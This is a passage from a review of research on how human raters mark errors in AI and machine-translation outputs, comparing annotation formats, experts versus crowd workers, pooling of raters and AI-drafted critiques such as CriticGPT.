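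However, raters also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9. This doesn't support the idea that comparison helps people find errors, and part of the time saved came from marking less. Time per segment fell by 31 per cent, but time per marked error fell by only 13 per cent. Raters may have skipped repeated errors, or they may have stopped marking trivial ones once they could see worse translations, but it is impossible to tell without reference flaws.

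The same tests again show that error counts depend on more than the tool. With the revised instructions and one translation on the screen, raters marked 3.5 errors per segment in the small test and 1.9 in the larger one. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the gap to different raters and a different selection of translation systems.

WMT (2026) adopted contrastive ESA for its 2026 campaign and planned to use the ratings as the "gold standard" for judging automatic scoring methods. WMT also treats the raters' marks as ground truth in a related contest for programs that detect errors. If the raters leave as many errors unmarked as those who marked 0.65 per segment in 2024, programs could often lose points for finding real errors.

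### Crowd workers and ten types of error

Unlike a translation, most AI writing has no original that raters can compare it with, and many of the people who judge it are not language professionals. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, tested whether crowd workers could mark errors in such writing. Their framework, Scarecrow, used paragraphs that continued the opening sentence of a real news article. Workers did not know whether a paragraph came from GPT-3, one of three older models or the article itself.

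To record an error, a worker highlighted the shortest passage that contained it, then filled in a form with one of ten error types, a severity from 1 to 3 and an explanation in their own words. Five types concern language: grammar and usage, text unrelated to the opening sentence, repetition, self-contradiction and incoherence. Three concern facts: bad maths, encyclopedic errors and violations of common sense. The last two, "technical jargon" and "needs Google", are for text that a reader can't understand or check without help.

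For repetition and self-contradiction, workers also marked the earlier passage that the error repeated or contradicted. The museum rater needed to link two spans in this way to report that the visit was described as taking both a morning and a whole day.

Dou and colleagues chose marked spans over comments on the whole text, which are less specific, and over a more structured analysis, which is harder to produce. They asked raters to mark the shortest possible span because researchers can later widen a mark to the sentence around it but cannot narrow one that covers too much. These are sensible reasons, but the researchers did not test marked spans against general comments.

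They developed the ten types through pilot studies in which 30 workers made 750 annotations of 60 paragraphs. For the main study, they paid each worker $40 to complete a training course with a test at the end, and accepted those who scored at least 90 out of 100. In the hardest part of the test, workers had to find at least five of seven known errors in a paragraph to get full marks.

Even trained workers missed many of the errors that others reported, so Dou and colleagues had ten people annotate each paragraph. At $3.50 per person, a paragraph of about 80 to 145 words and punctuation marks cost $35 to annotate. For 1,300 paragraphs, they collected about 13,000 annotations, which contained more than 41,000 error marks.

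Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but works for more than two raters, was above 0.6 for every error type and close to 1 for some. Most of this agreement was on words that workers left unmarked, because most words contain no error. The researchers therefore also measured what share of the words marked by one worker had the same type of mark from at least one of the other nine. The share was as low as 12 per cent for one type and was 61 per cent for another.

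They also compared each worker with the other nine combined. On average, a worker caught 35 per cent of the words the others marked as repetition and 31 per cent of those marked as unrelated to the opening sentence. The figures were 9 per cent for self-contradictions, 3 per cent for encyclopedic errors and 2 per cent for violations of common sense. Workers were best at noticing problems visible on the page and worst at those that required knowledge or reasoning. They missed some factual errors because they were not supposed to look up claims they marked as needing a search. The figures also don't measure true recall, since the other nine workers could be wrong.

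Raters in Dou and colleagues' study often marked errors that were not real. One author checked 160 marks, half on human-written news and half on text from GPT-3 at its best setting, and estimated that 48 per cent of the errors marked in the GPT-3 text were real, compared with only 9 per cent in the human text. These percentages are rough because only one person judged the marks, but they suggest that people asked to find errors will report some even when a text has very few. Current models write far more cleanly than GPT-3 did, so false marks may be a bigger problem now than in 2021.

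### What categories and severity levels add

Error categories help developers see what to fix. Using Scarecrow, Dou and colleagues found that larger models made fewer encyclopedic and common-sense errors, but that maths errors stopped declining before GPT-3. Popov and colleagues make a similar case for scoring accuracy and fluency separately. Their translators rated the human translation highest for fluency but rated two AI systems above it for accuracy.

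Error counts for a single category can also make a weak model look better than stronger ones. GPT-2 Small, the weakest model in the Scarecrow study, produced fewer self-contradictions than most of the others. Dou and colleagues think this was because its text was too incoherent to contain clear claims that could be contradicted.

The main drawback of categories is the time they take. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), which examines what happens when a second rater revises the first one's marks, says that ESA takes less time than MQM mainly because it has no categories. Long menus make choosing a category harder. According to Popov and colleagues, the core version of MQM has eight categories and 36 subcategories, and the full version has about 200 subcategories. Some overlap, such as "Date format" and "Date/time", while common faults such as tautology have no category. RATE has ten categories and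 an "other" option. Kocmi and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, in which raters only mark the errors and someone else classifies them later if a developer needs the detail.

Severity levels have more obvious uses. Dou and colleagues left the mildest grammar errors out of their analysis because workers disagreed about them so much. In ESA, the number of major errors predicted a rater's overall score much better than the number of minor ones. When Kocmi and colleagues looked for the weights that best predicted that score, a major error counted as much as 4.8 minor ones, close to the five in the MQM formula.

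Individual severity labels are less reliable. When the MQM raters repeated their task after two months, only 29.3 per cent of their marks overlapped with their earlier ones. The main category also matched for 18.9 per cent of all marks, and the severity matched for 16.9 per cent. Severity therefore matched for about 58 per cent of the overlapping marks. Two-thirds of all marks in this run were minor and one-third major, so labels chosen at random in those proportions would match 56 per cent of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). This calculation is not in the paper, and it is rough, because errors that people mark twice may be more serious than average. But it gives little reason to trust one rater's severity label for one error, even if the labels are useful in bulk.

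Popov and colleagues think two severity levels are too few. Their translators had five, and put 27 per cent of their marks in the middle one. Raters with only two levels would have had to call those errors major or minor. However, finer levels can only help if raters apply them consistently, and the MQM raters struggled to apply two levels consistently.

### Errors that nobody marks

Campaigns have advantages over small experiments because they cover thousands of outputs from real systems, and organisers sometimes collect several independent sets of marks. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), for example, uses data from WMT's 2023 campaign in which each segment went through three independent rounds of MQM. Researchers can use repeated rounds to measure how much the marks vary, but they cannot calculate recall because they do not know how many errors the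 translations contain.

Researchers can roughly estimate the total number of errors with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one group of raters catches about half of the errors that a second group found, it probably catches about half of all errors. In Popov and colleagues' study, the RATE translators marked 65 per cent of the errors that the in-house evaluators had found. If they caught the same share of all errors, their 4.66 marks per segment imply about 4.66 / 0.65 = 7.2 errors per segment. The evaluators made 3.34 marks per segment and caught 52 per cent of the translators' errors, which gives an estimate of 3.34 / 0.52 = 6.4. On these figures, the original raters, who made 0.65 marks per segment, caught about a tenth of the errors.

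The estimate doesn't account for some errors being easier to find than others, or for some marks being wrong. Both groups will tend to find the same obvious errors, which makes the estimated total too low, while false marks made by only one group raise it. Researchers could measure both problems by planting some subtle errors and having independent experts check a sample of the marks.

That check would be harder with MQM or ESA than with Scarecrow, because translation raters seldom have to explain their marks. A second translator who sees "two days" highlighted beside "zwei Wochen" needs no explanation. But if a rater highlights a sentence in an AI's legal advice and labels it a major factual error, a second person may have to repeat the research to check the label. Dou and colleagues collected an explanation with every mark, but they mainly counted the errors and left most of the explanations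 for others to study.

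## Comparisons of experts, non-experts and groups of raters

If one rater misses many flaws, a developer can find a more skilled rater or have several people check the same output. Skill clearly matters, as the fivefold gap between groups using ESA suggested. It is less obvious how many flaws several ordinary raters can catch together, or whether a better tool can make up for a lack of expertise.

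### What extra raters add in theory

Suppose that each rater notices a given flaw with probability p, whatever the other raters do. All n raters miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one of them notices it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each rater independently has a 0.3 probability of noticing a flaw, the probability that at least one notices it is 0.30 with one rater, 0.66 with three and 0.83 with five. Adding raters also increases false marks. If each rater wrongly flags a sound passage with probability 0.05, at least one of five raters flags it 23 per cent of the time. A developer can remove most false marks by keeping only those that at least two raters made, but this also removes marks on real flaws that only one person noticed.

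| Rule | Chance of catching a flaw | Chance of flagging a sound passage |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 30% | 5% |
| Three raters, keep every mark | 66% | 14% |
| Five raters, keep every mark | 83% | 23% |
| Five raters, keep marks that at least two made | 47% | 2% |

Suppose five raters mark an answer with three flaws and 20 sound passages. Keeping every mark gives the developer, on average, 2.5 real flaws and 4.5 false ones, a precision of about 36 per cent. Requiring two raters to agree leaves 1.4 real flaws and 0.5 false ones. This raises precision to about 76 per cent but misses more than half of the flaws. Keeping every mark makes sense if someone will check them all before use, because a false mark then only wastes time.

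Anchored comments make it practical to count how many raters found the same flaw, because a program can match marks that overlap. With general comments, someone has to read "the price is off" and "entry isn't £9" and decide that both describe the same flaw. Overlapping marks can still refer to different flaws, such as a false date and the tone of the same sentence, so the program should also compare the categories or the remarks.

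Research on user interfaces has long used the formula. Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, reported that individual evaluators found only 20 to 51 per cent of the problems in the interfaces they examined. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted the formula to 11 studies of evaluators or test users, and the fit was close. The average p was 0.31, but p was 0.12 in one study and 0.58 in another, so a developer should measure p rather than assume a value.

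The overlap between two raters' findings is enough for a first estimate of p and of the total number of flaws, as with the English-to-Russian translations. The estimate improves quickly with more people. With four people, the standard deviation of the estimated total in the 11 studies was 21 per cent of the number of problems found, and with six it was 9 per cent.

### Blind spots that raters share

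The formula overestimates how many flaws a group catches when some flaws are hard for everyone. Suppose raters notice half the flaws with probability 0.6 and never notice the other half. The average p is still 0.3, but five raters catch 49 per cent of the flaws instead of 83 per cent, and adding more raters cannot raise the figure above 50 per cent.

*Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) measured the gap between novices and specialists in finding usability problems. Nielsen gave three groups a printed dialogue between a customer and a telephone banking system, which had 16 known problems. The groups were 31 novices (computer science students with no training in interface design), 19 usability specialists, and 14 "double specialists" who also had experience with telephone systems. He drew many random teams from each group and counted a problem as found if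 at least one member had reported it.

| Evaluators | Problems found by one person | Problems found by a team |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% | 51% by five people |
| Usability specialists | 41% | 74% by three people, 87% by five |
| Double specialists | 60% | 81% by two people, 90% by three |

One double specialist found more problems than five novices did together. With p = 0.22, the formula predicts that five novices would find 71 per cent of the problems, but they found 51 per cent.

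Differences between the problems explain the gap. About two-thirds of the novices noticed that an error message came much too late, but none noticed that the system used "press" and "enter" for the same action. Applying the formula to each of the 16 problems separately and averaging the results gives about 50 per cent, almost exactly what the teams achieved. (This calculation is not in Nielsen's paper.)

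Expertise made the biggest difference where a problem called for knowledge of telephone systems. A spoken menu should describe each option before giving its number, so that callers don't have to remember the number while they wait to hear what it does. Only 3 per cent of novices and 11 per cent of usability specialists noticed that the system gave the number first, compared with 71 per cent of double specialists. The double specialists were no better than other specialists at noticing that "primary account" was an unclear name for a checking account.

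Even these figures overstate the share of problems that the evaluators found. Nielsen compiled the list of problems from his own review and the evaluators' reports, so the list omits anything that everyone missed. Any study of AI outputs that uses raters' pooled marks as its reference has the same weakness.

### Experts and trained crowd workers on AI summaries

*SNAC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared experts with crowd workers on AI-written summaries of books and films. Most of the sentences were fluent, but the stories were hard to follow. The researchers first asked three crowd workers to rate the coherence of 100 summaries from 1 to 5, and agreement was very low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19).

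The researchers then built a tool that showed a summary a few sentences at a time. Raters marked each error and assigned it one of seven types, such as a character who appears without introduction. Three members of the research team served as the experts. Eleven crowd workers took part after a paid qualification task, in which the researchers compared the workers' marks with the experts' and sent each worker individual feedback.

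Agreement (alpha) on whether a sentence contained any coherence error was 0.77 among experts and 0.59 among crowd workers. A yes-or-no judgement about one sentence is much easier than a five-point judgement about more than 500 words, so the threefold difference in agreement can't be attributed to marking errors alone. Agreement on which words contained an error depended heavily on the type of error.

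| Type of error | Alpha, experts | Alpha, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| New character without introduction | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Abrupt change of scene | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Reference to something not yet mentioned | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Contradiction | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Crowd workers agreed more about unexplained characters than experts did about changes of scene. Besides their skill, the experts had the advantage of belonging to the team that had defined the error types. Agreement on the last two types was low partly because raters began and ended their marks in different places. When the researchers treated overlapping marks as identical, the experts' agreement figures rose to 0.39 and 0.29.

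Goyal and colleagues also compared individual workers with the pooled marks of two others. One worker caught 71 per cent of the errors with characters, 36 per cent of the abrupt scene changes and 17 per cent of the missing references. If workers missed errors independently, three of them together would catch about 98 per cent of the errors with characters but only 43 per cent of the missing references. A developer who cares about missing references therefore needs more raters per summary, or raters who are better at spotting them.

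The researchers concluded that marks made by only one worker were usually real errors, so they kept every mark from all three workers. They discuss two convincing examples but do not report how many of these marks they checked. When Dou and colleagues checked crowd workers' marks on GPT-3 text, only about half were real errors. At that rate, keeping every mark would leave many false ones in the data.

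Pooling workers' marks did help with training a model to detect errors. After training on the pooled marks, T5-Large, a modest language model, had higher recall than a single worker on the three most common error types. For instance, it caught 49 per cent of abrupt scene changes, while the worker caught 36 per cent. Its precision was lower, partly because the comparison used only two workers' marks as the reference, while the model had learned from three.

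Workers were also more likely to leave a coherence error unmarked when the text was ungrammatical, especially in summaries from the smaller of the two book models. Adding more raters helps little if the same bad grammar distracts all of them.

### When a crowd prefers the wrong translation

Adding raters can't correct a preference that most of them share. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluated translations from WMT's 2020 campaign, which compared human translations with those of AI systems. Crowd workers and professional translators rated the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6, while a separate group of professionals marked errors using MQM.

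For English to German, the professionals using the scale ranked all three human translations above every AI system. The crowd workers ranked one of the three fifth, behind two AI systems. Linguists had produced this version by paraphrasing existing translations as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to rate. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers ranked an AI system first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten.

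The crowd also barely distinguished between good and bad translations. Their average scores for the ten sets of English-to-German translations ran from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ran from 3.32 to 5.16. The number of ratings or raters doesn't explain this difference well. Each segment received three professional ratings and only one from the crowd, but every average covered about 1,400 segments, so random errors should largely have cancelled out. The crowd also had far more raters, with 276 compared to six professionals.

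The two professional groups produced nearly the same ranking, even though one gave scores and the other marked errors. They agreed much less about individual segments. In this study, changing the raters altered the ranking more than changing the format did. But no crowd workers marked errors using MQM, so we can't tell whether doing so would have improved their judgements. It might have, because raters who must point to an error before lowering a score will find it harder to penalise a free but correct translation.

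Professionals also differed from one another. Of the six who marked errors in Chinese-to-English translations, the harshest gave an average penalty of 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50, although all six rated similar amounts of output from each system. Freitag and colleagues therefore recommend having the same people judge the outputs that a developer wants to compare.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting the use of crowd workers as evaluators tested older translation systems, and that the findings may not hold for better ones. The same is likely true of AI outputs generally. As systems improve, errors that anyone can spot become rarer, and a larger share of the remaining errors will take an expert to spot.

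### Pooled marks on medical abstracts

Two studies of medical abstracts show in more detail what happens when researchers combine anchored marks. The abstracts were not AI outputs, and raters marked information rather than flaws, so the results are about how people mark passages, not how well they criticise them.

In *A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes* (2018), Nye, Yang and colleagues had crowd workers mark every passage that described a clinical trial's participants, treatments or outcomes. At least three workers marked each of about 5,000 abstracts, and two medical students marked 200 of them as a reference. Individual workers were unreliable when measured against the crowd's pooled marks. The average worker had a precision of 34 per cent and a recall of 29 per cent for participants, and about 10 per cent on both measures for outcomes.

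The pooled marks were far better, but how much better depended on the pooling method. A majority vote counts a word as marked if most workers marked it. HMMCrowd, a statistical method, gives more weight to workers it estimates to be reliable and accounts for the fact that marks usually cover several words in a row. The table compares both methods with the medical students' combined marks.

| Passages about | Majority vote, precision | Majority vote, recall | HMMCrowd, precision | HMMCrowd, recall |
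|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 90% | 51% | 72% | 76% |
| Treatments | 84% | 43% | 64% | 80% |
| Outcomes | 71% | 58% | 50% | 81% |

Like the two-of-five rule, the majority vote produced few false marks and many omissions. HMMCrowd had a higher F1 than the majority vote for participants and treatments but a lower one for outcomes. Nye and colleagues used HMMCrowd to prepare the next stage, in which people examined the marked passages more closely. High recall mattered because nobody would return to passages missed in the first stage.

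Developers should be careful about borrowing methods that estimate raters' reliability from their agreement with each other. When used for critiques, these methods may give little weight to the one rater who notices subtle flaws, since that person will keep disagreeing with everyone else.

Lee and Sun (2019), in *A Study on Agreement in PICO Span Annotations*, examined the individual marks on the same abstracts. They calculated F1 between pairs of raters, first requiring identical passages and then accepting any overlap. Accepting any overlap raised F1 for descriptions of participants from 0.40 to 0.74 among experts, and from 0.20 to 0.44 among crowd workers on the same 200 abstracts. The pattern was similar for treatments and outcomes, so raters agreed more on the general location of a passage than on where it began and ended.

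Lee and Sun are right that this holds regardless of the raters' knowledge, but the crowd workers still agreed much less than the experts about which area of the text to mark. Their agreement on outcomes was only 0.26, even when any overlap counted as a match. Crowd workers also marked longer passages. Their marks for treatments averaged more than four words or symbols across the full set of abstracts, compared with about two for experts. Longer marks are more likely to overlap, and a rater who highlighted an entire abstract would match everyone who marked any part of it. A developer who matches marks by overlap should therefore limit the length of marks or check how much of the text each rater has covered.

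### Matches that arise by chance

Pooling critiques can make a crowd look more expert than it is. *Structuring, Aggregating, and Evaluating Crowdsourced Design Critique* (Luther, Tolentino and colleagues, 2015) introduced CrowdCrit, a tool in which people criticise a design by choosing from 70 ready-made statements, such as "Too much text", and can then mark the relevant area and add a comment. Fourteen crowd workers and three professional designers used it to critique three posters.

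On average, a crowd worker chose only 6 to 8 per cent of the statements that the experts had chosen for a poster. Together, the 14 workers matched 60, 55 and 45 per cent of the experts' statements on the three posters, compared with 57, 52 and 30 per cent for random choices.

The random choices did so well because there were so many of them. For each poster, the researchers drew 14 sets of four statements, or 56 in total. That many random picks from a list of 70 cover about 55 per cent of the list, and therefore about 55 per cent of any expert's selection. The low score on the third poster may have been an unlucky draw.

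The crowd's choices were still more precise than random picks, by about 12 percentage points on average. The crowd used at most 33 different statements on any poster, while 56 random picks would typically include about 39, so fewer of the crowd's choices were wrong. Studies that report how many expert criticisms a crowd matched should also report precision or a random baseline, especially if raters choose from a short menu.

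The experts were also an uncertain standard. Depending on the poster, they agreed with one another only slightly or not at all, so the researchers counted a statement as correct if any expert had chosen it. When they informally reviewed the crowd's criticisms that no expert had chosen, they found many that were legitimate, though minor.

### Reviewing in sequence or working separately

Raters can review each other's work instead of working independently. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, professional translators marked errors in translations, and then either the same translator or another one reviewed the marks, changing, deleting or adding to them. The reviewers were not told who or what had made the original marks.

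People who reviewed their own work kept more than 80 per cent of their marks unchanged but added new ones equal to 30 per cent of the original number for Chinese-to-English translations and 41 per cent for English-to-German. People who reviewed someone else's work deleted between a fifth and a quarter of the marks and added new ones equal to more than half the original number. Some of the benefit of reviewing therefore comes simply from looking again.

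To test whether review improved the marks, the researchers compared marks from separate sets of raters. When both sets of marks had been reviewed, agreement on the marked characters and their severity, measured by F1, rose from 0.31 to 0.36 in one Chinese-to-English comparison and from 0.32 to 0.39 in a similar English-to-German comparison.

These gains are fairly small, and part of them may be due to chance, because two people who both mark more text will overlap more. Agreement about which of two translations was better also rose, from 0.57 to 0.66 in the same English-to-German comparison, which is harder to explain by chance overlap. Reviewing marks from an AI system also brought raters closer to the reviewed human marks in almost every comparison.

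To test whether reviewers trust existing marks too much, the researchers took one document per language pair and falsely marked as errors one or two random words in its translations that no rater had objected to. The median reviewer kept 8.8 per cent of these false marks for Chinese to English and 13.5 per cent for English to German. The averages were higher, at 12.8 and 24.8 per cent, because a few reviewers kept far more, including one who kept 78.8 per cent. A developer who uses this method should regularly plant false marks to identify such reviewers. Reviewers may well keep more of the false marks that real colleagues make, because a plausible but mistaken criticism is harder to reject than a mark on a random word.

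*MQM Re-Annotation* does not compare reviewing in sequence with pooling the marks of two people who worked separately, but the simple model gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose again that each person catches a flaw with probability 0.3 and flags a sound passage with probability 0.05. Suppose also that a reviewer wrongly deletes a fifth of the marks on real errors, keeps 13.5 per cent of the false marks, and adds new marks at the same rates.

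| How two raters work | Chance of catching a flaw | Chance of flagging a sound passage |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, keep every mark | 51% | 10% |
| Separately, keep only shared marks | 9% | 0.25% |
| In sequence | 45% | 5% |

On these assumptions, reviewing in sequence catches nearly as many flaws as keeping every mark from reviewers who work separately, and it produces about half as many false marks. It suits a developer who wants one clean critique for each output. Counting how many people noticed each flaw, or estimating how many flaws everyone missed, requires independent marks, so a developer who needs either figure should have reviewers work separately. All the reviewers in this study were professionals who regularly used MQM, and the balance could shift with less skilled raters, who may be readier to accept the marks already on the screen.

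### Whether a rubric can stand in for expertise

Developers might need fewer experts if a tool could tell novices what to look for. When Luther and colleagues first asked crowd workers for open-ended feedback on designs, only five of 65 responses met their standard for good feedback: referring to a principle, describing a specific problem and suggesting what to do about it.

*Almost an Expert* (Yuan, Luther and colleagues, 2016) then tested a rubric directly. Fifteen design students submitted weather dashboards, and 12 experts and 24 novices critiqued them in CrowdCrit. The researchers randomly gave about half of the critics a rubric of eight design principles written by the course instructors, such as "Needs a clear visual hierarchy". The others had a comment box but no rubric, and everyone could mark parts of the design. The students then rated each comment's helpfulness from 1 to 10 without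 knowing who had written it. The table shows the average ratings, adjusted for the students' grades and the critics' vocabulary.

| Critics | No rubric | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5.76 | 6.69 |
| Experts | 6.79 | 7.00 |

Novices with the rubric scored almost as high as experts without it, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that a rubric can help novices produce feedback nearly as helpful as experts'. The study is too small to establish this firmly, since the 95 per cent interval for the difference between those two groups runs from about 0.9 points in the novices' favour to 1.3 in the experts'. It also does not establish that the rubric helped novices more than experts, because the test for this difference was not significant (p = 0.25).

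The rubric may also have raised the ratings without improving the critics' judgement. When critics chose a principle, the tool added the instructors' description of it to the comment that the student read. A novice who wrote "This layout is messy" could therefore send the student a full sentence about organising information along a grid. Comments from the rubric groups were more specific and had longer sentences, but the instructors had written some of those words. The principles also closely matched the course's grading criteria, which gave students another reason to value them.

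Ratings of single comments don't measure how much feedback each critic gives. Almost all the experts came from a freelancing site, where critics wrote an average of 4.3 comments per design, compared with 2.0 for critics from the crowdsourcing site. Even if the comments were equally good, one freelancer would have given the student about twice as much feedback. The freelancers also earned five times as much per design, so the gap may reflect pay as well as expertise.

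Experts also explained themselves better. Among comments that the students rated 9 or 10, about half of those by experts without the rubric gave a strong reason for the criticism or suggestion, compared with about a fifth of those by novices with the rubric. This matters for scalable oversight, where a second person needs a reason that they can check. The study did not measure whether the criticisms were correct or how many real problems each group found.

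A rubric should work best when a novice can recognise a flaw once someone has named it. Most people can see that a page has no clear focus, or that a summary contradicts itself, if they know to look. But a reminder to check a drug dose doesn't help a rater who doesn't know the right one. Contractors' lack of domain knowledge was also a problem in the CriticGPT work. Krause, Garncarz and colleagues point out in *Critique style guide* that writing a rubric takes domain experts, and that a rubric for one area of design may not suit another.

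### Studying format, expertise and numbers together

None of these experiments varies the format, the raters' expertise and the number of raters together. Yuan and colleagues varied format and expertise but did not compare groups of different sizes. Nielsen varied expertise and group size but used a single format. Freitag and colleagues came close to varying both format and expertise on AI outputs, but their crowd workers never marked errors.

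It is still unclear whether a developer with a fixed budget should pay one expert to write general comments or five novices to mark passages with the help of a rubric. The evidence on expertise, pooling and rubrics comes from different tasks, so we can't simply add the effects together. A rubric might even make pooling less useful by directing all five novices to the same flaws.

An experiment could test expertise, feedback format and number of raters with only four groups. Experts and novices would each be split between two formats, and all would critique AI outputs that contain planted flaws. Varying the number of raters would require no further groups. If enough people critique each output separately, researchers can form random teams of any size afterwards, as Nielsen did, and calculate each team's recall and precision. They could then compare teams that cost the same. The outputs should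 include both obvious flaws and flaws that only a specialist is likely to recognise, because an average over easy flaws would overstate how well novice teams perform.

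## Experiments in which an AI drafts critiques for the rater

A rubric lists the kinds of flaw raters should look for. An AI can go further by drafting the critique. The rater can then check specific claims, which should be easier than searching for every flaw alone. OpenAI ran the two best-known experiments on this, in 2022 and 2024. Today's models are much better critics than the models tested then, but we can still learn a lot from the results about how people treat a draft and how to measure whether it helped.

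### Suggested critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), raters criticised short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer text. One summary, which had to describe the setting of a story about a king called Steve, placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

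The researchers trained a language model on critiques by raters from the same pool and had it write eight critiques of each summary. The tool removed duplicates and listed the rest in order of a score that predicted whether a person would find the critique valid and helpful. Raters could see the scores, and could click a "use" button to copy a critique into their form and edit it there.

Raters had no time limit and were asked to write as many different critiques as they could. Some summaries came from the model and some from people. With suggestions, raters reported about 50 per cent more critiques. They found flaws in 78 per cent of the model's own summaries, up from 54 per cent without suggestions, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The biggest increases were in minor flaws and omissions, but raters also reported more major flaws.

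Raters edited only 15.3 per cent of the suggestions they used. They used about as many suggestions as unaided raters wrote critiques. If assisted raters reported one and a half times as many critiques in all, they wrote only about half as many of their own as unaided raters did. This needn't be a loss, since some suggestions must have duplicated critiques they would have written anyway, but it suggests that the list partly replaced their own search for flaws.

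An earlier trial varied the number of suggestions.

| Suggestions shown | Average time | Average number of critiques |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 minutes | 0.74 |
| Four | 5.8 minutes | 1.06 |
| Eight | 6.3 minutes | 1.31 |

Raters shown eight suggestions took no longer than raters shown none and produced more critiques, so the time per critique fell from about 8.5 minutes to 4.8. But more suggestions do not always reveal more flaws. In one published sample from a related test, five critiques remained after duplicates were removed, and all five were about the misspelling "principals".

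Saunders and colleagues also tried anchoring the suggestions. When a rater clicked on one, the tool highlighted supporting quotations in the summary or the source text. This saved raters a little under a minute but had no effect on the number of critiques they found. Highlighting any wording that the critique and the text had in common saved almost as much time. These results fit the earlier evidence that anchors make a comment easier to act on, but it remains doubtful that they help people notice flaws.

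### Summaries with a hidden flaw

Raters could have reported more critiques just by accepting bad suggestions. To check for this, Saunders and colleagues asked some raters to write misleading summaries, each with a serious flaw that was hard to spot, and to record what the flaw was. Most summaries had only one of these reference flaws. The writers later read other raters' critiques and judged whether each was valid and whether any covered the hidden flaw.

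Assisted raters found the hidden flaw 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for unaided raters. Each figure has a standard error of five points, which gives a 95 per cent interval for the gap of roughly 4 to 32 points (calculated here, not taken from the paper). The suggestions therefore probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, and assisted raters still missed more than half of the flaws.

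Precision hardly changed with assistance. The writers accepted 71 per cent of critiques from assisted raters and 73 per cent from unaided ones. But because assisted raters reported more critiques, they also reported more invalid ones. The published averages imply that invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

An AI can only suggest flaws that it can put into words, so a rater who relies on its suggestions will miss flaws that it detects but can't describe. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at picking the stronger of two summaries than at writing critiques that would lead a person to the same choice. This gap did not shrink as the models grew.

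### CriticGPT and its planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied a harder task, reviewing code written by ChatGPT. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write critiques that pair each quoted piece of code with a description of what is wrong with it.

In one example, a user wanted a function that would open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT quoted that line and warned that an attacker could get past the check with a similarly named folder. A path beginning with "/safedir2" would pass, for example. CriticGPT also commented on other lines, and the researchers note that it exaggerated how serious those problems were.

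To create reference flaws, the researchers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors could run an AI critic on the altered code, and were supposed to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but say it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also tested CriticGPT on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had caught. These were easier to find, as one would expect, since a rater had already found them.

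Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They answered each question on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Question about the critique | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Does it point out the reference bug? | Recall of one known flaw |
| Does it miss any clear and severe problem? | Recall of serious flaws in general |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | Trivial claims |
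| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | False claims |
| How concise is it? | Economy |
| How good is it compared with the others? | Overall helpfulness |

The separate questions distinguish a critique that names a serious bug but also makes a false claim from one that makes two true but trivial points. A single score would hide this difference. The questions about nitpicks and fake problems are cruder than precision, however, because a critique with one false claim in ten gets the same answer as one with one false claim in two.

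Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned the reference bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of the bug. Without one, each contractor first has to work out what is wrong with the code, and anyone who misses the main bug may mistake a correct comment about it for a false alarm.

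This agreement seems to have mattered for training. Critics trained without the planted-bug code did much worse in automated tests, and the researchers suspect that inconsistent ratings were the cause. But before the researchers added the search procedure described below, CriticGPT had learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A developer who plants flaws should therefore include the kinds that real outputs contain, such as omissions.

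### Raters with a pre-filled form

The contractors also wrote critiques. They came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of most of the code. They could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. In the assisted condition, their form already contained CriticGPT's comments. They commonly kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often edited one or added their own.

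On natural bugs, contractors assisted by CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than unaided contractors, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Their critiques contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's, though more than those of people working alone. This is what we would expect from people who mostly filter the draft, since deleting a false comment improves precision but cannot improve recall.

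Contractors preferred critiques written with CriticGPT's help to unaided human critiques in about 60 per cent of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to the unaided ones in about 63 per cent. These figures are too close to show whether the raters' filtering made the critiques better or worse overall.

McAleese and colleagues say that unaided contractors caught fewer bugs than the AI mainly because they made fewer comments. They add that some contractors lacked the necessary knowledge (of a particular Python library, for example) and that some bugs were hard. Asking unaided contractors for a minimum number of comments would have been a simpler way to address the first problem, but the researchers did not try it. It might have raised the contractors' recall, although they would probably have made more false claims too.

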